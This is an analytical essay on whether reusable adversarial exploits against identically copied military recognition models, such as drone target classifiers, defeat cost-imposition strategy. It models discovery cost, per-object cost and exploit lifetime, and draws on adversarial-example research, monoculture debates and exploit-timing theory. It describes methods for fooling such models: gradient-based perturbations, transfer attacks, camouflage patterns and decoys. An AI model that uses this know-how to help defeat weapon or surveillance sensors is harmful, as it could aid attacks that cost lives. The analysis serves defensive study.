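# Reusable exploits against mass-produced military AI and the logic of cost imposition

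## The argument: one flaw, many identical copies

Some drones, missiles and surveillance systems use artificial intelligence to identify tanks, radars or command posts in images from cameras and other sensors. The maker trains one recognition model and installs it in every unit of a given type. The operator is the side that fields the model, and the deceiver is the side that tries to fool it to protect its own forces. An exploit is any repeatable way of making the model err, such as a computed pattern, a coat of paint or a way of moving.

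No current defence makes such a model impossible to fool. Cost imposition has a more modest aim, which is to make fooling the model cost the deceiver more than the protected target is worth. Mass production seems to defeat that aim. The strongest form of the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Every fielded copy, meaning each drone, missile or sensor of a type, runs the same trained model. A trick that fools one copy will therefore fool them all.
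2. An exploit is information. Finding it may be expensive, but using it again costs almost nothing.
3. Ordinary decoys lack this property. A dummy tank or a false command post draws fire at one place, and the deceiver must build each one.
4. Making a model harder to fool mostly makes exploits harder to find, which raises a price that the deceiver pays only once.
5. So raising the cost of deception cannot protect a mass-produced model.

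The argument conflates three quantities. The discovery cost, F, is what the deceiver pays once to find a working exploit. The per-object cost, c, is what the deceiver pays to apply it to each vehicle or site. The exploit lifetime is the time, or the number of uses, before the operator notices the exploit, retrains or otherwise changes the model, and updates every copy. The argument is hard to fault on F, since a one-time cost falls per use as the exploit is reused. But it also assumes that c is close to zero and that the lifetime is long, and neither follows from the copies being identical.

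### Why identical copies err alike

A recognition model is a large mathematical function that takes in the numbers that make up an image and returns a score for each kind of object it can name. The function has adjustable numbers called parameters, from a few to hundreds of billions of them, as Lohn explains in *Hacking AI* (2020), a primer for policymakers. During training, engineers feed the model examples, usually with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the scores fit. Some models keep learning after training, while others are frozen and always give the same output for the same input. If a frozen model's parameters are copied to ten thousand drones, every copy has the same flaws as well as the same abilities.

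But copies of a model are guaranteed to respond identically only to identical inputs, and two drones almost never receive identical images. One might view a tank from 300 metres at noon, another from two kilometres at dusk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) lists viewing distance, angle, lighting and the limits of the camera among the distortions that a physical attack has to withstand. An exploit that works from only one angle fools every copy that looks from that angle and no others. Shared parameters make a shared failure possible, but whether it happens in the field depends on how well the exploit works as conditions change.

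The best-studied exploits are adversarial examples, which are inputs that stay close to an ordinary one but make the model give an answer the attacker has chosen. To show how little effort this takes, Lohn started with a photograph of Healy Hall, a castle-like building at Georgetown University, which a common image classifier labelled "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence. The attack program then searched for a change δ to the image x that made the classifier's error L(x + δ, "triceratops") as small as possible, while no pixel moved by more than a fixed limit ε. It used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the triceratops score and trims back any change that has passed the limit. The classifier labelled the resulting image "triceratops" with 99.9 percent confidence, although to a human eye it looks the same as the original. Lohn ran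 the attack on a free online computing service, so F was close to zero in this case.

That low price depended on having the classifier's parameters. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, and black-box when the attacker has little or none. A black-box attacker can send the model test images and study its outputs, which typically takes fewer than a thousand images with recent methods. Or the attacker can build an exploit against a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. Both routes are difficult in war, where an attacker can't submit a thousand test images to an enemy missile. But mass production helps the attacker again here, because the more copies an operator sends over enemy territory, the more likely it is that one comes down intact, and a captured copy may hold the parameters of all the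 rest. Lohn mentions that an attacker could also break into the company that designs the drone.

A single exploit can also work on many images. NIST describes work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who computed small patterns that each cause errors when added to most images, and found that the patterns also cause errors in networks of different design. Attackers don't always need to compute an exploit. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring.

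### Scharre's warning, and the comparison with soldiers

The military worry about shared flaws is a decade old. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2016) considered a failure mode "replicated in other autonomous weapons of the same type". A military might then face large numbers of weapons failing at once. Scharre states the point conditionally in the summary and, in the body of the report, calls it likely that identical systems share a software flaw.

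The danger Scharre fears in the report is mass fratricide, in which weapons attack their own side and keep firing until they run out of ammunition. This could happen through a malfunction or because an enemy has learned to manipulate the weapons' behaviour. The damage depends on how long a weapon acts before a person can intervene. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars, the American HARM missile, which flies for about four and a half minutes, and the Harpy, which can circle for more than two and a half hours looking for a target. If both had the same seeker with the same flaw, the Harpy would have far more time to find a wrong target.

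The proposed safeguard is a person who approves each strike. This makes sense against false targets, because the person can look at the picture and refuse. It does much less against a hidden vehicle, because if the model never flags the vehicle, the person has no strike to review. Exploits that hide vehicles probably also keep working for longer, since a drone that flies past a real tank reports an empty field, while a missile that hits a dummy leaves evidence.

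Scharre argues that people are "idiosyncratic". Thousands of soldiers across a front are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way, and this diversity protects an army against mass failure. If one sentry mistakes a dummy for a tank, a colleague may not. A second copy of a frozen model offers no such check, because it would misread the same scene in the same way.

This seems right about individual soldiers but gives armies too much credit. In its field manual on deception, the U.S. Army (2019) treats shared human biases as something planners can use: people cling to what they already believe, generalise from a few cases, and stop noticing what happens every day. Tricks that exploit these biases have fooled whole institutions. In February 1942 German forces jammed British radar at the same hour each day until British crews blamed the interference on the atmosphere,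 and then three German warships slipped out of Brest. Egypt mobilised its reservists twenty-three times before it attacked Israel in 1973.

But they were slow to prepare, and each served only one occasion. One of the manual's maxims is to hold a deception asset back until the stakes are high, on the assumption that it may be worthless after a single use. Britain, for example, controlled Germany's spies on its soil and saved them for the Normandy landings. The claim about AI is that an exploit can be reused, so a deceiver can use it against one drone on Monday and a thousand on Tuesday. This is because people learn from being fooled, though sometimes badly and late, whereas a frozen model keeps the same flaw until its operator changes it.

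### False targets and missed targets

A deceiver can want either of two errors from a model, and they cost different amounts to produce. A decoy creates a false target. The U.S. Army defines it as an imitation of a person, object or phenomenon, intended to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation. Concealment creates a missed target: the real object is there, and the enemy cannot observe or recognise it. (Camouflage, which makes an object blend into its surroundings, serves the same end.)

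*Like Moths to a False Flame* (Dolan, 2025), written by an intelligence trainer at the US Army's National Training Center, describes what a good decoy command post needs. Its radios must transmit like the real ones, because enemy listening posts search for signals first and send a drone to look afterwards. It needs vehicles, tents and antennas for the drone to see. It also needs heat, which soldiers can fake by piping a vehicle's exhaust through a mock generator. Dolan suggests using broken antennas, worn-out cables and damaged tents to save money. Even with a decoy in place, soldiers must still hide the real command post by setting its antennas well away from it, maintaining radio discipline and using a smaller, less recognisable layout.

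So the premise that the deceiver must build decoys one by one holds for decoys of this kind. Against a model that works without human review, a decoy might be much cruder. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune in which image classifiers labelled what looked to people like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. In principle, a printed sheet could replace a dummy tank, at least until a person looks at the picture. Somebody would still have to print each sheet, carry it forward and put it out.

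Concealment also has a cost for each object, so the premise that an exploit is "information" is overstated. The file that describes a pattern can be copied for free, but painting the pattern on every vehicle in a battalion, and repainting it after a month of mud, takes material and labour. A way of parking or moving that makes the model err needs no paint, but it restricts what the unit can do. Concealment still has one large advantage over decoys, because a decoy that works gets hit and must be replaced, while a pattern that works stays on a surviving vehicle and can work again the next day. The argument from reuse is therefore strongest for concealment.

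### Where cost imposition comes from

The idea that imposing expenses on an enemy is worthwhile in itself predates this technology. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, examined when a country should count those expenses as a benefit. In a contest where one side's loss is the other's gain, a move can be worthwhile even if the enemy blocks it completely, as long as the enemy spends more on blocking it than the other side spent on making it.

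In Schelling's example, a hundred-dollar nylon vest stops a five-cent bullet. The cost-exchange ratio is what one side spends on a measure divided by what the other must spend to counter it, so for the buyer of the bullet it is 1 to 2,000. Anyone who values their life will buy the vest whatever the ratio, but the ratio helps show whether the bullet was worth buying. If the vest is expensive, the bullet was a very good investment, even though the wearer is unhurt.

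The best-known official test came out of missile defence. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed research into defences against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, gave a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985 (State Department, *Editorial Note*). *A Curious Criterion* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the speech, in which Nitze required new defences to be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that adding to the defence had to be cheap enough that the other side would have no incentive to add missiles to overcome it. That June, the State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985) set out the same test as policy, requiring extra offensive arms to cost more than the extra defence needed to defeat them.

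Critics and supporters then disputed the costs. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quotes a Soviet claim that effective countermeasures would cost only 1 to 2 percent as much as the defence, and replies that costs change as technology does.

Nitze's test compares costs at the margin, which matters a great deal for AI. Marginal cost is the added cost of one more use, once the first has been paid for. Suppose an operator spends heavily on making its model hard to fool, and the deceiver spends heavily on an exploit that works anyway. F has then already been spent, so if c is tiny, the next deception costs almost nothing and the operator fails the test, however large F was.

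Nitze's 1986 version of the test, which Costlow also quotes, compares the cost of keeping the defence effective with the cost of developing countermeasures as well as building more missiles. For AI, that means considering what happens after the operator repairs the model. If the operator can fix it cheaply and the fix holds, the deceiver has to pay again to discover an exploit, and F becomes a recurring expense. The argument from reuse treats F as a one-time payment, which is true only while the exploit works.

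Costlow thinks the test has more authority than it deserves. It assumes that the adversary knows the true ratio and is willing and able to spend the money. More importantly, it leaves out the value of what the defence protects. The United States paid about $13 billion for the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, and a weapon that could sink it surely costs far less, yet nobody rejects carriers on that ground alone. Likewise, if a pattern that fools AI costs as much as the missile it defeats but saves a tank worth many times more, a sensible deceiver will pay for it. An unfavourable cost-exchange ratio won't deter deception unless the deceiver's cost also exceeds the gain.

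Later writers widened the idea from weapons to rivalry between states. Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, separates cost imposition from denial. Denial tries to convince a competitor that it cannot achieve its aims, while cost imposition tries to convince it that achieving them would be too expensive. A successful cost-imposition strategy imposes high costs on the competitor at little cost to the side that starts it.

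A model that could not be fooled would achieve denial, but past research gives little hope of building one. NIST notes that researchers have repeatedly published defences that stronger attacks then broke, that the widely used algorithms have no security proofs of the kind used in cryptography, and that training a model on adversarial examples, one of the more promising remedies, lowers its accuracy. Lohn adds that developers often cannot patch these flaws the way they patch ordinary software, though defences can raise an attacker's costs in some narrow cases. Operators are therefore left mostly with trying to raise those costs.

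Both the operator and the deceiver can impose costs on each other. The operator makes deception expensive by keeping the model secret, hardening it, checking its output against other sensors and repairing it quickly. The deceiver makes attack expensive, for example with decoys that draw fire, which are worthwhile whenever they cost less than the munitions they absorb. Dolan's false command post also lures enemy artillery into revealing itself by firing at a worthless target. A reusable exploit threatens only the operator's effort to impose costs. It gives the deceiver a cheaper way to impose them, so reuse does not defeat cost imposition in general.

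Mass production is itself a way to impose costs on an adversary. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* describes the case for replacing a few expensive satellites with many cheap ones, because an adversary would have to spend far more on attacking or jamming them than it could gain. The same reasoning favours swarms of cheap drones. It works if the adversary must pay again for each unit it defeats, but a flaw shared by every unit could remove that repeated expense.

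Whether it does so depends on three things that the argument takes for granted: whether an exploit that fools one copy fools all of them across the distances, angles and light in which they operate; how much each further use costs when c includes paint, labour and lost freedom of movement; and how long the exploit lasts before the operator notices it and repairs every copy.

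## Economic models of reusing an exploit

Economists use the term "information goods" for things that cost a lot to make once and almost nothing to copy, such as software, films and recorded music. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, applied the idea to online crime, citing the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, who wrote that competition between sellers of commodity information "pushes prices to zero". A computed camouflage pattern is also an information good, but putting it on a truck adds the cost of a coat of paint each time.

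### The break-even rule

Suppose a deceiver wants to hide trucks from drones. Let V be what one truck is worth to the deceiver, and let p be the amount by which the exploit lowers a truck's chance of destruction. If drones would destroy 70 percent of unprotected trucks and 20 percent of protected ones, p is 0.5. Each use of the exploit then saves pV on average and costs c. After n uses the deceiver has gained n(pV − c) and has paid the discovery cost F once, so deception pays when

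n(pV − c) > F

One use means protecting one truck for as long as the paint or other means of deception lasts. The rule treats all trucks as equally valuable and assumes that the exploit keeps working, which overstates the deceiver's advantage.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an exploit costs $2 million to find (F) and $1,000 to apply to each truck (c), and that each application has a 0.5 chance (p) of yielding a benefit worth $100,000 (V). Each use then brings in $49,000 net on average, so the exploit pays for itself at the 41st truck. If the operator hardens the model until an exploit costs ten times as much to find, the break-even point moves to the 409th truck. That would stop a militia with 300 trucks but not an army with 20,000. If instead each application costs $60,000, perhaps because the pattern needs a special material that weather ruins, each use loses $10,000 on average.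 The deceiver would then lose money however many trucks it had, even if it got the exploit for free.

Raising c imposes more cost on the deceiver than raising F, because a dollar added to c costs the deceiver n dollars, while a dollar added to F costs only one. The argument from reuse is right that making exploits harder to find does little to protect a large army, but it wrongly assumes that the operator has no other cost to raise.

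Raising c works best when the hidden objects are cheap, because c has to reach pV. That threshold is $50,000 for the truck, but $2 million for a $4 million radar (another invented figure) with the same p. No paint job costs that much, so the operator could raise c far enough only if hiding the radar made it nearly useless, for example because it had to stay switched off.

The operator can also reduce the other term, pV. *Imposing Costs On Cyber Attackers*, a paper on computer security, separates measures that raise an attacker's costs from "profit-reducing" ones, which shrink what the attacker gets for the same effort. Both kinds reduce pV − c, and in practice one measure often has both effects. A heat sensor on the drone lowers p for a truck that has only paint, and to restore p the deceiver must buy insulation for every truck, which raises c. Deterring the deceiver by lowering p alone is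 hard, though, because with c at $1,000 the operator would have to push p below 0.01.

### Counting drones and counting trucks

Under this rule, the deceiver's cost does not depend on how many drones the operator fields. The deceiver pays F once and c for each truck, whether ten drones fly overhead or ten thousand, so doubling the fleet does not make the deceiver spend more on paint. The argument from reuse is right about this, and the point is a serious one.

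Decoys differ from patterns because each strike uses up a dummy, so the deceiver's costs depend on the size of the operator's arsenal. Their designs are just as reusable, since an army can copy the plans for a good dummy truck as freely as it copies a pattern. Decoys therefore obey the same rule, usually with a low F and a high c. A painted pattern costs nothing per enemy drone, but the deceiver must put it on every truck. A trick of movement, such as an unusual spacing between vehicles that makes the model err, may cost nothing per drone or per truck, although it limits drivers' freedom. It comes closest to the costless exploit described in the argument.

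Dummies can be a better purchase than an AI exploit even when the exploit has a low per-object cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a dummy costs $50,000 to design and $10,000 to build, and that each one lowers a real truck's chance of destruction by 0.5, as the exploit does. The dummies pay for themselves at the second truck. The exploit, with its $2 million discovery cost, becomes cheaper overall than the dummies only at the 217th. A deceiver with a small force or a short war might sensibly build dummies instead of exploiting the model's flaws.

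Identical copies do matter on the benefit side, through p. Suppose ten drones each look once at a patterned truck, each has a 0.9 chance of missing it, and the truck is lost if any of them recognises it. If the drones err independently, the chance that all ten miss is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If they err identically, so that one miss means ten, the chance is 0.9. The chance of losing the truck therefore falls from about two in three to one in ten, although each drone is individually just as good in both cases.

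This difference changes the break-even point. If the drones would certainly have found a bare truck, p is 0.35 against independent observers and 0.9 against identical ones. With the other figures as before, the exploit pays for itself after 60 trucks in the first case and 23 in the second. The effect on the threshold for c is larger. Deception stops being worthwhile at a per-object cost of about $35,000 against independent observers and $90,000 against identical ones. The $60,000 pattern, which never paid for itself at a p of 0.5, does so after 67 trucks against identical observers. Mass production therefore weakens even the strong form of cost imposition, because it makes each painted truck safer.

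A real fleet probably falls between the two extremes, because no two drones have quite the same view. Fielding a second model might also make the drones less likely to fail together. Suppose five drones run one model and five run another, and a pattern has a 0.9 probability of fooling all five drones in a group and otherwise fools none. If the two groups err independently, the chance that all ten drones miss the truck is 0.81, only slightly better for the operator than 0.9. But if the pattern fools only one model, the other five drones find the truck and the exploit fails. The benefit of a second model therefore depends on how many weaknesses the two models share, which researchers have measured in the laboratory.

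### Attacks that scale

The distinction between a one-time cost and a cost per target comes largely from research on online crime. Herley sought to explain why most of the nearly two billion people then online escaped harm even though they neglected basic precautions. The explanation depends on how an attacker's costs grow with the number of targets. An attacker who targets N people earns N times the yield (the share of attacks that succeed) times the average value of a victim, so doubling N doubles the reward. Doubling N also doubles the cost of a non-scalable attack, which takes effort for each victim, but it less than doubles the cost of a scalable attack such as spam.

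Mass attacks can reach far more people than targeted ones. In one documented spam campaign, 350 million messages brought in $2,800. That sum would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 victims. In one experiment, tailored phishing messages fooled 72 percent of people, while generic ones fooled 16 percent. But a yield 4.5 times higher cannot make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people. The targeted attacker therefore has to look for unusually rich victims, and *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* concludes that most users never meet such an attack.

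An exploit against a military model scales even better than spam when measured by the number of drones it fools, because fooling more drones adds no cost. But each truck has to be painted, so the cost grows with the number of trucks, and in that respect the exploit is more like a targeted attack. Herley (2016) makes the general point in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that any cost that grows in proportion to the number of targets stops an attack from being scalable. Attacks that require physical closeness are not scalable, for example, because getting near a million users costs far more than getting near one.

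That conclusion depends on how many trucks are painted. The deceiver's total cost is F + cn, where F is the fixed cost, c is the cost per truck and n is the number of trucks. Doubling n adds little to the total as long as cn is small relative to F. If F is $2 million and c is $1,000, the two parts are equal only at 2,000 trucks, and painting a second hundred trucks adds $100,000 to a bill of $2.1 million. For most forces, then, a cheap pattern would behave like a scalable attack, even if it doesn't meet the definition at very large numbers.

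A military deceiver also has more at stake than a spammer. Each message in that spam campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent, so a charge of one cent per message would have ended the business. A deceiver protecting a $100,000 truck can afford to spend tens of thousands of dollars per object. Evidence from online crime shows that costs per target shape what attackers do, but it understates the difficulty of the operator's task.

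Another of Herley's observations carries over better. Thieves can steal bank passwords in bulk, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so the thieves need "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on in an irreversible form. Each mule can make only one or two transfers, so the thefts can grow only as fast as thieves recruit mules, however many passwords they hold. An army might likewise send a pattern to every unit in an hour and then wait weeks for its workshops to paint the trucks. The slow step limits n, which makes it a good target for an operator.

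Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, give a reason to worry more about mass production. They argue that a large-scale attack has to be profitable on average across everyone it reaches, so even a serious weakness may be worthless to criminals if few people have it. In one example, they suppose that 1 percent of users choose their dog's name as a bank password, that a program can find the dog's name online for 1 percent, and that it can find the bank username for 1 percent. An attacker then gets into one account per million users. If a hundred attackers try the same trick, they all reach the same account and have to share it.

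How common a weakness is matters at least as much as how severe it is. Most internet users are safe partly because their weaknesses differ and an attacker can't tell in advance who has which. A fleet of identical models lacks this protection because a weakness in one copy is present in all of them, so the attacker wastes no effort on finding the susceptible ones.

Florêncio and Herley also limit their model to attackers who want money. This excludes people who want revenge or fame, and "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for skilled and patient intruders who pursue a particular victim. An army is more like those intruders than like a spammer. It may spend more than $100,000 to save a truck that carries the only bridging equipment for a crossing. The break-even rule can handle this if V is the truck's value to the operation instead of its purchase price, but then the operator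 will find it hard to know both V and the value of c that would deter the deceiver.

### Break once, break everywhere

Copy protection is a closer parallel to a fleet of identical models. A film studio sells millions of discs that play on millions of devices, all with the same protection. Biddle, England and colleagues (2002), in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, called this danger "break once, break everywhere". A system is weak if someone who breaks one device can use the same break on every other device of its class, and strong if the knowledge gained from one device is useless on the rest.

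Their standard example of a weak system is CSS, the scrambling scheme on DVDs. After programmers defeated it, their code, De-CSS, spread across websites and newsgroups and even onto T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. Only a few people had borne F, and everyone else got the code for free.

A frozen recognition model is weak in the same sense, at least for drones that see the target under similar conditions. But the two cases differ in two ways, both of which favour the operator. Someone who unlocks a film has a perfect copy at no further expense, so c is close to zero, whereas each truck needs paint. The unlocked copies also still play after the studio changes its locks, while a repaired model may recognise a truck that was hidden from the earlier version.

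Makers of copy protection expect people to break their systems, so they design them to be updated in the field, an approach they call renewability. Satellite broadcasters went further and changed the keys that unlock their signals every few seconds. Biddle and colleagues were sceptical of a proposal to build watermark detectors into the hardware of consumer devices. They predicted that attackers would defeat such hardware within days, while customers would expect to keep it for years. A missile that spends ten years in a sealed container with no way to load new software would have the same problem.

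The other remedy is to make every copy different. Biddle and colleagues say that schemes that require a distributor to individualise each object will be expensive. They exclude military secrets from their subject because few people hold them. But a mass-produced model is harder to keep secret, because the enemy may capture a copy.

### The software monoculture debate

A dispute that began in 2003 centred on the cost of making copies different. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, a population of computers so alike that they share the same flaws. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that backup machines protect against random faults, but don't help if they share a flaw that lets one attack reach them all. They proposed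 that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

In an exchange with Dave Aucsmith, who defended standardisation, Geer argued that those who run a unique and essential system, such as an airport's approach radar, should make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker (Geer and Aucsmith, *Monoculture*, 2003). For masses of identical machines, he thought the only answer was diversity. If he was right and this applies to drones, mass production defeats cost imposition.

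Geer and colleagues' simpler warning, that many machines can fail for the same reason, still applies, but their fear of cascades doesn't. In a cascade, each infected computer attacks the next, as happened with the Slammer and Nimda worms. A painted truck has to fool each drone separately as it flies past, although a network of drones that share their findings could pass on a false report.

Aucsmith (2003), in *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, questioned what it means for computers to run "essentially the same software". Schneier, who had co-written the original warning about software monocultures, later accepted much of this argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Schneier cited the Storm worm, which infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs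 and settings, and some had already received a patch.

This reply is weaker for AI models. Ten thousand drones can have identical parameters and cameras, and their maker may have strong reasons to keep their settings identical too. Their different views of the target may protect some of them, as different firewalls protected some computers. But an attacker can search for a pattern that works across many views, whereas a worm's author could not foresee a billion private configurations.

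Diversity also costs money. Aucsmith compared a company's computers to an airline's fleet. An airline could fly many types of aircraft so that one design defect would never ground them all, but it standardises to save on purchase and maintenance. Schneier added that one system in expert hands is safer than two in less expert ones. A military that splits its engineers and training images between two recognition models might well end up with two poor ones. Cowan (2003), in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, expressed the objection as a cost-exchange ratio, in which using two different systems about doubles both the attacker's effort to defeat them and the defender's effort to deploy them. By that reckoning, the operator pays for a second model and only raises the deceiver's break-even point from 41 trucks to 82.

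Schneier's last objection was that two varieties are little better than one. Potato farmers in South America are safe because they grow hundreds of varieties. A mixed network may even be less secure, since an intruder can enter through its weakest part.

Model diversity offers more protection against concealment than it did against worms. An intruder needs only one way into a network, but someone hiding a truck must fool every model that looks for it, so each additional model is another chance to fail. Cowan's doubling also assumes that the attacker can use both exploits side by side, and a truck can carry only one paint pattern at a time. If the pattern that fools one model leaves the truck visible to the other, the deceiver must find a single pattern that fools both, which may cost far more than twice F or prove impossible. Diversity offers less protection against decoys, because a dummy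 that fools only one of two models can still draw a missile.

Later writers looked for a compromise that keeps the savings of a monoculture. Birman, in *Security Risks from a Software Monoculture*, a report on a research workshop, distinguished attacks on the way people configure computers, which a monoculture helps to prevent, from attacks on flaws in the technology itself, which it amplifies. Artificial diversity could counter some of the second kind. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, accordingly judged a monoculture with automated diversity to be a very sensible defence. (This is Fred Schneider, a different person from Bruce Schneier.)

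Software can make copies of a system differ automatically. Many operating systems, for example, randomise where a program's parts sit in memory, so an exploit that depends on a fixed location fails on the next computer. Herley cites this technique, address space layout randomisation, as one that turns a scalable attack into a non-scalable one. An operator could try the same thing by giving each batch of drones a slightly different version of the model, which should cost much less than designing a second system from scratch. But two models trained on the same images might misidentify the same truck even if all their parameters differ, so this helps only if the versions don't share the weakness the attacker has found.

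### Repairs copy as cheaply as exploits

The argument from reuse overlooks that the operator's repair, like the exploit, is an information good. Once engineers have found a repair for one copy of a model, they can send it to ten thousand others for little more than the cost of transmission. Identical copies therefore let one repair protect the whole fleet, just as they let one exploit fool it. An army of human soldiers lacks this advantage because it can warn every sentry about a new enemy trick but can't quickly make them all able to recognise it.

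Ordinary software offers some evidence about how the race between attackers and defenders turns out. Ransbotham and Mitra, in Schneier's *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), studied intrusion alerts from 960 clients of an American security company during 2006 and 2007. They compared flaws that researchers had announced publicly at once with flaws first reported privately to give the software's maker time to prepare a patch. Immediate announcement gives attackers and defenders the same free information. Attacks on the announced flaws began to spread sooner and reached slightly more systems, but the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. Ransbotham and Mitra think the announcements also made defenders quicker. However, all the clients were paying for professional protection, and attackers may have turned to people who weren't.

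A patch can be easy to copy and still be slow to take effect. Geer and colleagues point out that Microsoft had published the patch that would have stopped Slammer six months before the worm struck. Many ordinary users never installed patches. Operators of critical systems often held back because they could not risk an untested change, and in complicated software a patch may introduce a new flaw. A military operator has both problems, since some drones will be out of contact or in storage, and commanders will want tests before they change the model in a weapon. The operator also has to know that a repair is needed, and if an exploit hides a truck from every drone, the drones will report nothing that reveals the failure.

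A repair imposes different costs on the two sides. The deceiver has to pay F again to find a new exploit and, if the exploit is a pattern, c again to repaint every truck. With a thousand trucks and the earlier figures, that comes to $2 million for discovery and $1 million for paint. The operator pays once to find the repair and then very little for each drone, so mass production helps the operator in this respect. A deceiver who relies on a way of moving doesn't have to repaint the trucks but still has to teach drivers a new way to move.

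Repair also restores some of F's importance. A high discovery cost is a weak defence if the deceiver can spread it over any number of trucks, but a repair limits that number. With F at $2 million, a deceiver whose exploit stops working after 30 trucks has lost $530,000, while one whose exploit lasts for 1,000 has gained $47 million. The deceiver wants to use the exploit as widely as possible before the repair, but wide use may itself alert the operator.

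## Models of when to use an exploit that can be discovered

Every time a deceiver uses an exploit, the operator gets another chance to notice it. A second drone may pass over with a heat sensor, or infantry may follow wheel tracks into a field that the model had classified as empty. If the operator then repairs the model, the deceiver loses all the exploit's remaining uses. The marginal cost of protecting one more truck is therefore the cost of the paint, c, plus the chance of exposure times the value of those remaining uses, a term that the argument from reuse leaves out.

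### The cost of exposure

The invented deceiver in the break-even example paid $2 million for an exploit, netted $49,000 per truck and recovered the money at the 41st truck. Suppose that each use also carries a chance q that the operator spots the exploit and repairs every copy before the next use. The exploit then lasts 1/q uses on average, including the one that gives it away. With q at 5 percent, the deceiver gets 20 uses, which bring in $980,000, and the search doesn't pay. With q at 1 percent, 100 uses bring in $4.9 million, and it does. On average, a search pays when

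(pV − c)/q > F

In this example the exploit breaks even at a q of just under 2.5 percent. An operator that catches one truck in 40, and repairs the model each time, makes the exploit a bad investment even though most deceptions succeed. The same calculation applies after every repair, when the deceiver must decide whether to pay for another search.

This works only if searching is expensive. If F were $200,000 instead of $2 million, the operator would have to catch about one truck in four. If F were below $49,000, a single use would repay the search, and no amount of vigilance would be enough. Fast repair would do little against a physical exploit that was as cheap to find as Lohn's triceratops image. Fast repair and making exploits harder to find therefore complement each other, and an operator who does only one may get little for the money.

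An exploit also keeps working until the operator fixes its drones. Suppose the deceiver protects three trucks a day, each use has a 5 percent chance of exposing the exploit, and the operator needs a week to update its drones after spotting it. The deceiver gets 21 more uses during that week, which raises the average number of uses from 20 to 41, just enough to pay for the search.

Exposure can cost far more than paint. If each use has a 1 percent chance of exposing an exploit worth $4.9 million, the expected loss is $49,000, which together with $1,000 for paint equals the $50,000 gained from the use. A deceiver who always had another truck to protect and could keep the exploit forever would gain nothing by using it today instead of tomorrow, and should save it whenever today's truck is worth less than usual. In practice, even an unused exploit can be lost, because the operator may retrain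 the model for unrelated reasons or find the flaw in its own tests.

### Axelrod and Iliev's formula

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) works out how to balance the risk of using an exploit in a computer attack against the risk of keeping it. It compares this to a spymaster deciding when to use a double agent. The spymaster should wait for an important occasion, but not so long that the enemy catches the agent first.

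In this model, an exploit has two properties, each a probability. Stealth, S, is the chance that an exploit used now will still work next year. Persistence, P, is the chance that an exploit left unused now will still work next year. The stakes are what the owner would gain by using the exploit this year. The owner knows the present stakes but only the odds of future ones. A discount rate, w, reduces the weight of later gains. If w is 0.9, a gain next year counts for 90 percent of the same gain today. The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the exploit only in years when the stakes reach it.

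Let r be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, and let G be the average gain in such years. Let U be the value of the exploit, including its future uses. (Axelrod and Iliev write V, which already stands for the value of a truck.) With probability r, the owner gains G and is left with an exploit worth wSU. Otherwise the owner waits and is left with one worth wPU. So

U = r(G + wSU) + (1 − r)wPU

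and collecting the terms in U gives

U = rG / [1 − wP + rw(P − S)]

In their example, a die roll sets the stakes, so each year is equally likely to offer any gain from 1 to 6. Persistence is 0.8, stealth is 0.4 and the discount rate is 0.9. An owner who acts on any roll has r = 1 and G = 3.5, and the exploit is worth 5.47. An owner who waits for a 6 has r = 1/6 and G = 6, but the exploit is worth only 2.94 because it may stop working before a 6 comes up. The best policy is to act on a 3 or more, which makes the exploit worth 5.77.

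Persistence and stealth both make an exploit more valuable, but high persistence favours waiting while high stealth favours early use. If persistence is only 0.1, the owner should act on any roll, since the exploit will probably be useless next year anyway. If persistence is 1 and stealth is 0.5, the owner should wait for a 4. When stealth equals persistence, using the exploit adds no risk of losing it, so the owner should use it every year. If both are 0.8, the exploit is worth 12.5.

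This suggests that a deceiver should use concealment early and often, because it leaves little evidence and so has high stealth. Cheap false targets have low stealth, so the deceiver should save them for when the stakes are high.

Rare but enormous stakes also favour waiting. Axelrod and Iliev replace the die's payoffs with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which they think is closer to international affairs. With the same persistence and stealth as in the first example, the best threshold is 8, so the owner acts in three years out of six instead of four. They therefore warn that a country should not judge its own vulnerability by what it sees when the stakes are low or moderate. If an operator's drones perform well in months of skirmishing, the enemy may have no exploit, or may be saving one for higher stakes.

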